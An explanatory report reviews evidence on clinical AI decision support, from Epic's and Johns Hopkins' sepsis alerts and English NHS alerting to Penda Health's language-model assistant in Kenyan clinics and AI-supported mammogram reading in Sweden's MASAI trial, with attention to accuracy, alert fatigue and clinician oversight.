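Epic Systems supplies record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculated a score every 15 minutes by combining items from a patient's record, each with a fixed weight. If the score reached a threshold, the software could alert a nurse or doctor. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model before independent researchers published a large test of it.

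In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked whether Epic's model had flagged the patients who later developed sepsis. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher score to the one with sepsis only 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

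Most of the gap came from what Epic had trained the model to predict. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, told the university that the model therefore predicted the sepsis clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Such a model can look accurate even when its alerts flag sepsis that doctors already suspect. The Michigan team did not count alerts as successes if they came after a clinician had acted.

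Epic replied that the team had set the alert threshold too low. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company recommended a higher threshold for doctors and nurses to reduce false positives. A higher threshold would have done so, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, would have missed more.

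### How false alarms accumulate

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospital stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases and caught 843. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, so nurses and doctors following up on them would have found no sepsis in 6,128, or about 88%.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
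| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33% (843 of 2,552) and its specificity was 83% (29,775 of 35,903). Because there were 14 stays without sepsis for each stay with it, only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. If they re-examined patients every time the score crossed the threshold, to find sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would have needed 109 examinations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

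Even a correct alert helps only if the doctor hasn't already acted. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics anyway. An alert might have made a difference for the other 183, or one for every 38 flagged hospital stays. A doctor who starts ignoring the alerts after a few weeks may be responding reasonably to the evidence, but she will then also ignore alerts for patients whose sepsis she has missed.

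The number of alerts can also change suddenly. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so the increase does not prove that the model had become less accurate. Nurses at Michigan still complained of excessive alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. At another large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026).

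A poor model can still help if the right people receive its alerts. In a randomised quality-improvement trial in an emergency department, clinicians and pharmacists received alerts from Epic's first model. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that patients whose doctors got the alerts received antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. Pharmacists may have helped by preparing the drugs faster, which would have saved time even when the doctor had already recognised the sepsis.

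### Epic's second version

Epic released a rebuilt model in November 2022. It replaced the fixed weights with many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on data from their own past patients. The model is trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection.

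*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems while the old model ran silently. The new model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 65% to 84% for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site, 13% to 26% of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

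The new version is clearly better, but 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged were still false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or have too many alerts. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations still ran the original, four years after the Michigan results.

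*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared 86,884 hospital stays at one health system before clinicians could see scores from Epic's sepsis model with 14,254 stays from August to December 2024, after they could. The researchers trained statistical models on the earlier patients to estimate what would have happened to the later ones without the alerts. They expected 1.82% of the later patients to die, and 1.21% did. Clinicians gave antibiotics in 43.5% of the later stays, below the expected 47.0%, which somewhat eases the worry that alerts lead doctors to overprescribe.

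The fall in deaths is too large to credit to the alerts alone. Inpatient deaths fell by a third, but only about a third of hospital deaths involve sepsis, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those. Something else probably changed too. For example, the later period left out January to March, when winter infections are common, and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that appear in the records. The study is weak evidence that the alerts saved lives, though it shows no sign of harm.

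### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) came from a team led by Suchi Saria at Johns Hopkins University. Between April 2018 and March 2020, the team studied its use at two academic and three community hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington, DC. At one of the community hospitals, as *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes, it succeeded a rule-based alert that popped up whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria. TREWS worked differently:

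1. The software combined a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, notes and medical history into a risk estimate. The team had set each hospital's threshold to catch 80% of cases in its past records.
2. If the estimate crossed the threshold, an icon appeared next to the patient's name in the record system. It did not interrupt other work or demand an answer.
3. A nurse could check the patient first and escalate the alert if there were signs of infection or confusion.
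4. A doctor or other senior clinician clicked the icon and saw what had triggered the alert, the estimated risk of severe sepsis and death, and which treatments the patient had already received.
5. On the same page, the clinician recorded whether she believed the patient had sepsis at that moment. She remained free to treat or not.

The software flagged 31,591 of 469,419 hospital visits, or 6.7%. Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, written for the American Medical Association, that the software caught 82% of the 9,805 sepsis cases the team later identified from the records. Clinicians entered a judgement for 89% of the flagged patients, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated.

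The fifth step makes this a good example of demonstrable oversight, because anyone with access to the data can compare the clinician's judgement with what the records later showed. The two disagreed in both directions. Clinicians had confirmed sepsis in only 71% of the evaluated patients who met the team's later definition, though some of the others may not yet have had sepsis when the clinician evaluated them. Clinicians also confirmed sepsis in 10,644 patients, of whom only 5,388 met the later definition. The definition may have missed real cases, but the alerts may also have led doctors to diagnose sepsis in patients who didn't have it. The team acknowledged that it had not measured unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions.

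Whether clinicians responded promptly to an alert depended more on who received it than on which patient it concerned. Among patients with sepsis who had not yet been prescribed antibiotics, emergency department clinicians were 22% more likely than those on other wards to enter a judgement within three hours. Clinicians who had recently responded to another alert were also 22% more likely to do so. Prompt responses were more common on the day shift and for patients over 70. They were less common on wards that had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which suggests alert fatigue even with a relatively accurate tool.

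The patient's condition mattered more once a clinician had opened the alert. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert about a patient with sepsis if the patient was young, lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill in ways that complicated the diagnosis. They also dismissed more alerts in the evening and at night. A warning could presumably add most to a doctor's own judgement when the patient lacks typical symptoms, so dismissing alerts about these patients limits how much good the alerts can do.

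### Prompt confirmation and survival

In a five-hospital comparison, patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours received their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than other flagged patients with sepsis, after adjustment. Their death rate was also 18.7% lower in relative terms. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) cites a Johns Hopkins statement that the tool "has already reduced deaths by nearly 20%" in dozens of hospitals. If that figure comes from the five-hospital comparison, the statement presents a difference between two groups of patients as an effect of the software.

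Every patient in the comparison had triggered a TREWS alert, so the result concerns how clinicians responded to the system and includes no hospital working without it. The study also did not randomly assign patients to a prompt or slow response, and the slow-response group included patients whose alerts a clinician had dismissed. A doctor who has just decided that a patient has sepsis will order antibiotics sooner than one who has decided the patient does not, so part of the 1.85-hour difference would appear even if the alert had given neither doctor new information.

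To try to make the groups comparable, the team adjusted for age, chronic disease, severity of illness, symptoms, time of day, ward workload and the clinician's experience with the tool. For the analysis of antibiotic timing, it also excluded patients who already had an antibiotic order when the alert came or who received no antibiotics in the following 24 hours. Apart from age, patients' characteristics did not significantly predict who got a prompt evaluation, which is the team's best evidence against the objection that clinicians who responded promptly had easier patients.

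Patients whose alerts got a prompt answer, right or wrong, received antibiotics 1.12 hours sooner than patients whose alerts didn't. This difference is smaller than the one for confirmed alerts, but it is more credible because it doesn't depend on whether the doctor agreed with the alert. Whether doctors confirmed an alert depended on the patient's condition, and they were more likely to dismiss alerts for the sickest patients. Adjusting for severity reduces this problem but is unlikely to remove it, because doctors at the bedside see things that no severity score includes.

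The size of the mortality difference is also a reason for caution. If each hour of delay increases deaths by 4%, 1.85 hours would account for a difference of about 7%, well under half of the 18.7%. Faster fluids and closer monitoring could explain some of the rest, but so could differences between the patients.

Saria, the senior author, founded and holds shares in Bayesian Health, which sells the system. Johns Hopkins also holds shares and is entitled to part of the revenue. The researchers disclosed these interests, and the university reviewed and approved the arrangement. The conflict makes a trial by independent researchers more valuable, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong. Such a trial is especially valuable now that institutions are acting on the evidence. The FDA cleared the company's sepsis monitor in May 2026, and in September Bayesian Health announced that Medicare,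 the federal insurance programme for older Americans, had approved an extra payment for using it.

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial at a single hospital in Thailand, where 68% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had machine-learning alerts, compared with about 60% under standard care. Alerts can therefore speed up treatment, but it remains uncertain whether TREWS saves lives and, if so, how many.

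### Digital alerts in English hospitals

English hospitals adopted much simpler software. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) used freedom of information requests to survey hospital trusts, which run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. Of 85 trusts with electronic records, 59 used digital sepsis alerts. Most alerts added up points for abnormal vital signs, as nurses had previously done on paper. The survey found no trust using an algorithm learned from patient data.

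The researchers then examined deaths among about 608,000 patients with serious infections at three trusts between 2010 and 2020. Death rates were lower at all three after each introduced a screening tool, but patients and admission patterns had changed over the decade, and death rates were already changing beforehand. After the researchers accounted for this, only one trust showed a clear overall reduction, with 14% lower odds of death (margin of error 5% to 21%). At the other two, only older patients appeared to benefit.

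As a check, the researchers looked at patients with bleeding in the upper gut, whom a sepsis alert shouldn't affect, and found no matching fall in deaths. This makes their result more convincing than a plain before-and-after comparison, although it can't rule out some other improvement in infection care. The study also shows how easily a before-and-after comparison can overstate an alert's benefit. Deaths fell at all three trusts, but at two of them the apparent benefit for patients as a whole disappeared on closer analysis.

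The successful trust's alert used blood test results as well as vital signs, which may have helped. Honeyford and colleagues also interviewed 22 health professionals, who described the alerts as one of several things they considered, not a substitute for their own judgement. They found the alerts most useful on general wards with few senior doctors, and least useful in intensive care, where staff already watch patients closely. It also mattered whether hospitals had a round-the-clock emergency team to call on, enough staff and few competing alerts.

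### Why clinicians answered one alert and ignored another

Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, while staff at one health system acknowledged 13% of Epic's. Both tools only advised clinicians, so human control over treatment can't explain the gap. The percentages come from different hospitals and measure somewhat different things, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much better TREWS was received.

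Accuracy may well be the main explanation. About one in four patients flagged by TREWS had sepsis, compared with one in eight at Michigan, and TREWS flagged a much smaller share of patients. The TREWS test was less strict, because its figures include alerts that came after treatment had begun. Still, staff responded less after days with many alerts, which suggests that volume matters. At two of the four health systems that evaluated Epic's second version, about a quarter of flagged patients had sepsis, much as with TREWS. If staff there still ignore most alerts, accuracy can't be the main explanation.

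Duke University Hospital's experience shows that the way an alert is delivered can matter. Its Sepsis Watch system sent warnings to specially trained nurses, who reviewed each patient's record and then telephoned the emergency doctor. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors. The nurses generally thought the system was accurate, but the doctors trusted it less. One doctor described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow", and another complained of reliably getting a call an hour after ordering blood cultures. The nurses' review did not make an alert welcome when it interrupted a doctor with something the doctor already suspected.

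Training may explain part of the difference between the two groups at Duke. The nurses had extensive in-person training, while the doctors heard about the system in meetings and by email. The nurses also ran the programme and saw data on its success, so they had other reasons to like it. At Johns Hopkins, educators met staff before the launch and recruited local clinicians to champion the tool. The higher response rate among recent users fits the idea that familiarity builds trust, but people who liked TREWS from the start would also have used it more.

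The effect of asking clinicians to record a judgement is the hardest to isolate, because the 89% figure itself measures completed judgements and no hospital ran TREWS without the evaluation page for comparison. The request may have prompted some clinicians to look at patients they would otherwise have passed over, but it could also have put others off. Some Duke doctors feared a malpractice suit if they decided against treatment after an alert and the patient then developed sepsis, and a written dismissal would give a plaintiff's lawyer better evidence than a phone call. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins still recorded their judgement for most alerts, even if some shared this fear.

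## AI Consult in Kenyan primary care

AI Consult, which Penda Health runs in its Kenyan clinics, comments on almost any complaint a patient brings and usually advises clinicians who are not doctors. Sepsis alerts, by contrast, cover one condition and are used in hospitals with plenty of doctors. Clinicians at Penda first had to press a button to use AI Consult, but it later ran automatically during every visit, so the clinics provide evidence on how design affects use. Researchers have also graded the software's advice and how clinicians acted on it.

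### Clinical officers and the traffic light

Penda, a social enterprise founded in 2012, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that are open day and night and receive more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who can diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer interviewed in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without specialists for backup.

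Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the current version works:

1. The clinical officer types into the patient's electronic record. Each time she finishes a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the record system sends the details so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI. Penda's standing instructions to the model summarise Kenyan guidelines and what its clinics can offer.
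2. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
3. Green appears as a tick and means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that she can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that she must acknowledge before she continues.
4. She changes her plan or leaves it alone. If she changes it, the model checks it again.

Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but then she got a yellow warning about his fast heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

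AI Consult is advisory software (level A1) because it can make a clinician look at a warning but can't alter a prescription. The software checks the clinician's work, and the clinician then decides whether the software is right, so there are two layers of review instead of the usual one.

### From a button to a background check

The first version, introduced in February 2024, required clinicians to press a button and choose the kind of feedback they wanted. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, measured its use across 258,106 visits between February and October 2024 and gathered the views of 42 staff, 26 of them clinical officers. Clinicians used the tool in 21.7% of visits overall, and the share rose from 4% to 47% over the eight months. Korom and colleagues put eventual adoption at about 60%. Either figure is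 respectable for an optional tool, but reaching it took months of training and peer support, and clinicians still saw a large share of patients without it.

The interviews suggest this was because some clinicians turned to the tool only for complex or ambiguous cases, and others used it occasionally to confirm a decision. Obong'o and colleagues conclude that overconfidence will limit the use of a tool clinicians must call up, because a clinician who feels sure of a diagnosis has no reason to consult it. Njeri thought the baby had a cold, so she might well not have opened such a tool. Staff also complained about slow internet and advice to use drugs that weren't available in Kenya.

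Clinicians rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, so dislike of the advice doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs on every visit instead of only when the clinician asks, so the share of visits it covers can't measure uptake. Penda instead tracked how often a visit was "left in red", meaning the model's last response on some part of the visit was still red. It also ran the software silently for clinicians without access, to see how many red warnings they would have left unresolved.

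In the first month, clinicians who could see the warnings left only slightly fewer visits in red than those who couldn't, with both groups at 35% to 40%. The difference was small partly because responses were slow and red warnings did not always appear.

From March 2025, Penda worked to get clinicians to respond to the tool's warnings. Peer champions explained the tool and coached their colleagues. Managers tracked each clinician's responses and told clinicians their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

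Background delivery meant that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice, but getting them to act on it took more work. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from training, because Penda also made the software faster and more reliable. Clinicians can also game the measure, since one who knows that managers count red warnings may clear a warning by adding a sentence to her notes. The colours did track quality, though. Independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the final response on the diagnosis was red, compared with 21% where it was green.

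### Fewer errors in the visit records

Korom and colleagues used this rollout for a quality-improvement study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, graded the records of 5,666 visits. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

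These are relative reductions. The study also reports that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Together, the figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Even with the tool, the physicians found a treatment error in about half of visits, using a standard that covered follow-up plans and advice to patients as well as drugs.

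The reduction in treatment errors during the first month was only 4.3%, with a margin of error that included no effect, which fits the poor response to red warnings at the time. Results later improved, but visits took more of the clinician's attention, a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool compared with 13.0 without it.

The main weakness is that the physicians graded records without seeing the patients. The software prompts clinicians for missing details, and those who had it wrote longer notes, so some errors may have disappeared because clinicians recorded things they would have done anyway. Another weakness is that two physicians grading the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error.

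OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. It also advised on the tool's further development, according to its *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). Random assignment and blinded graders limit how much OpenAI's interests could have influenced the result, but an independently funded trial was the obvious next step.

### A trial with two answers

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published that trial in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, with funding from the Gates Foundation. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the background version, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned 3 and 14 days after the visit. The trial counted a treatment failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms,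 needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians, who also didn't know the patient's group, decided which cases qualified.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.08. Odds are failures divided by non-failures, and a ratio below 1 favours the tool. The raw counts give a ratio of about 1.08, so adjustment changed the tool's apparent effect from slightly harmful to helpful.

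The likely explanation is where the patients were. The researchers randomised clinical officers, who saw very different numbers of patients at different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the patients and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, whichever group sees more patients there will look worse. An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go:

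| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at clinic A, with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Failures at clinic B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Failures at both clinics | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall because most of the patients in its group attended clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's adjusted ratio allows for differences between clinics and between officers, so it is the fairer comparison. The estimates also favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics.

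The fairer comparison is still inconclusive, because its margin of error runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, or from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and explained that it was not statistically significant. Readers could still think that fewer patients in the tool's group had failures, when slightly more did.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, but few interventions in primary care could halve the failure rate. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

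### Better notes without better outcomes

The expert panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. Notes written with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Patients did no better within 14 days, but there are good reasons to expect this. In University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many conditions in primary care get better by themselves. A child who gets an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will usually recover anyway. An adult whose high blood pressure goes unnoticed will probably feel no different two weeks later, though the mistake may affect their health in ten years.

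The notes may have improved more than the care did. The record system let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the graders may sometimes have been rating the model's wording. Agweyu and colleagues also checked several specific practices. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of the feverish patients examined with the tool and 79% without it. The corresponding figures were 4.7% and 5.5% for new diagnoses of high blood pressure among eligible adults, and only 5.1% and 5.8% for testing patients they identified as at risk of diabetes. None of these differences was statistically significant, and some of the groups were small, but the results give little support to the idea that practice changed much.

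Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. Unlike in the earlier study, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool.

The comparison group may also have learned from AI Consult before the trial. The button version was available across Penda's clinics in 2024, and the trial began within days of the end of the quality-improvement study. In that study, the share of visits that triggered a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they learned to avoid some mistakes. If officers in the comparison group had already learned the same lessons, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

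In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. Clinic physicians examined the same patients and judged both plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. This design can better distinguish the quality of care from the quality of the notes, because a wrong diagnosis that looks convincing in the notes is more likely to be caught.

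### What clinicians did with the advice

In the Kenyan trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red warning. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinician's decision whether to follow the advice justified in 284 cases.

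Bad advice can't explain most of the 716 unjustified decisions, because only 82 pieces of advice were not rated safe. That leaves at least 634 decisions in which the advice was rated safe. Outright refusal doesn't explain all of them either. Clinicians followed the advice fully or not at all in 427 cases, so they must have followed it in part in at least 289 of the unjustified decisions.

The panel may have been too harsh, because the experts judged from the documents. A clinician may know that the patient can't afford a test, or may carry out a step without recording it. Red warnings also appear when the model finds a serious problem, so the 28.4% doesn't measure clinical officers' decisions in general. Still, missing context doesn't easily explain such a large shortfall. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas Penda had previously coached and ranked its clinicians.

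An earlier study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether clinicians stop harmful advice. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used the button version, and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of these visits, the recommendation reached the final notes, fully in 25 cases and partly in 42. Clinicians kept it out of the notes in the other 48 (about 42% of the 115). By the study's count, clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

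Clinicians sticking with their first plans could explain much of both percentages, without any preference for bad advice or special trust in the model. When the researchers re-examined the cases rated as major safety concerns, they found that many were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. If the clinician then left the plan alone, the harmful recommendation counted as having reached the final notes. Leaving the plan alone would also mean ignoring good advice to change it, and clinicians made no changes in response to the model in 62% of visits.

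That explanation doesn't cover every case. In one of the study's examples, a clinician followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the 115 recommendations. Some ratings were debatable, and one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns.

Both studies suggest that a clinician's final say is a weak safeguard when she has no reliable way to tell good advice from bad. The tool is most useful where her knowledge is limited, which is also where she is least able to spot its mistakes. The studies don't show that she should have to obey it. In the red-warning cases, obedience would have meant acting on 42 pieces of advice that experts considered unsafe or inappropriate, and one dangerous prescription could do more harm than many missed improvements. Penda's ranking system has a similar drawback, because a clinician can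 raise her rank by accepting bad advice as well as good. Experiments that deliberately include errors in the advice test automation bias more directly.

As with TREWS, outsiders can check how clinicians reviewed the AI's advice, here by comparing the clinician's first notes, the model's response and the final notes. Their findings can differ sharply from a provider's own. Penda's internal audit of 100 early cases found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of responses had been harmful by the audit's standard, the chance of finding none in 100 would have been about 1 in 3,000, so Penda's staff and the later reviewers probably applied different standards.

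Even detailed records can lack the information an inspector would need to tell a clinician's mistake from a software fault. During the first month of the background version, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model issued several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen the warnings, because they weren't reliably visible and the system did not yet track acknowledgements.

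### Transfer to other health systems

Penda had unusually good conditions for such a tool. It had used electronic records since 2017, and its clinics have laboratories and pharmacies on site, so clinicians could often act on the advice immediately. Even so, Penda had to coach some clinicians to type their notes during the visit, because those who typed them afterwards got the warning when the patient had already gone to collect the medicine. A rural public clinic with paper records and an unreliable connection could not simply install the software.

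Such a clinic might have more to gain. Korom and Kiptinness (2022), in *Primary care in Kenya*, argue that decision support helps most where care is weakest, and that specialists in rich countries already perform too well for it to add much. But Penda's standards may have been too high for the trial to show a large effect. An earlier rule-based system, together with other improvements, had raised Penda's adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. The places with the most room to improve may therefore be the least able to run the tool. Richard Riley, another of the trial's authors, told the University of Birmingham that the results still need testing in higher-income countries.

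Regulation may differ too. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, and another country's might not.

The results also come from a single model, GPT-4o, which was well behind the best available models by the time the trial appeared. Penda designed the tool so that it could switch to another model. A stronger one would probably give less harmful advice and suggest fewer drugs that a clinic can't supply. Clinicians would not necessarily act on its advice, however, since most of the decisions that the experts called unjustified concerned sound advice.

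## AI as a reader in breast cancer screening

At Penda's clinics, AI added a second check for clinicians who mostly worked alone. Breast screening in many countries already has a second check, because two radiologists examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Screening programmes are now using AI to do part of the second radiologist's job, which reduces human oversight.

### Two readers and too few radiologists

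In double reading, two radiologists each examine the mammogram and judge whether the woman should come back for more tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. If the image is hard to judge, a group of radiologists usually meets to decide. European guidelines recommend double reading because a single reader misses more cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more cancer for every 2,300 extra readings.

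Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal images, and many countries are short of radiologists. In LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, Stephen Harden, president of the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, says that over 20% of breast radiologists will retire by 2030, according to the college's research. The second reader is the obvious one for AI to replace, since a doctor still sees the image and can answer for the decision.

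### The MASAI protocol

Kristina Lång of Lund University led the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. It enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, Lång and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Software called Transpara gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that each score would cover about a tenth of examinations.
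2. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images unmarked and then again with the software's marks on suspicious areas.
4. The radiologists decided whom to recall. Their instructions were to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

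The researchers showed radiologists the AI scores to influence their decisions. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. This approach relies on automation bias, which is risky because wrong AI scores have misled radiologists in experiments.

The radiologists still overruled the software often. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 2,875 had a score of 10. Radiologists recalled 416 of them, and half of those had cancer. They recalled only 189 of even the 490 women flagged as the riskiest 1%. Automatically recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have led to about seven times as many recalls in that group, so the radiologists' review was clearly more than a formality.

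### More cancers found with less reading

The first 40,000 women in the AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. Lång and colleagues did not measure reading time, but they estimate that this reduction would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work, assuming 50 examinations an hour.

The results for all the women come from Lund University's *AI-supported breast cancer screening*, its later announcement *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

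| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers at screening, with only seven more false alarms. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never have caused harm, and finding them exposes women to treatment they don't need. A higher detection rate alone therefore doesn't show that screening has improved.

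### Cancers between screening rounds

An interval cancer is one not found at screening but diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Some grow quickly after a normal mammogram, but Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% had already looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

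The interval-cancer rate was the trial's main outcome because it addresses two concerns. The rate should rise if reading most images only once missed dangerous cancers, and fall if the extra cancers found at screening would soon have caused symptoms. It is still an indirect measure, since the purpose of screening is to prevent deaths.

Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a relative reduction of 12%. The margin of error ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. They had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they could. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but not that it is better. There were also fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 compared with 48), but the researchers report this difference only descriptively.

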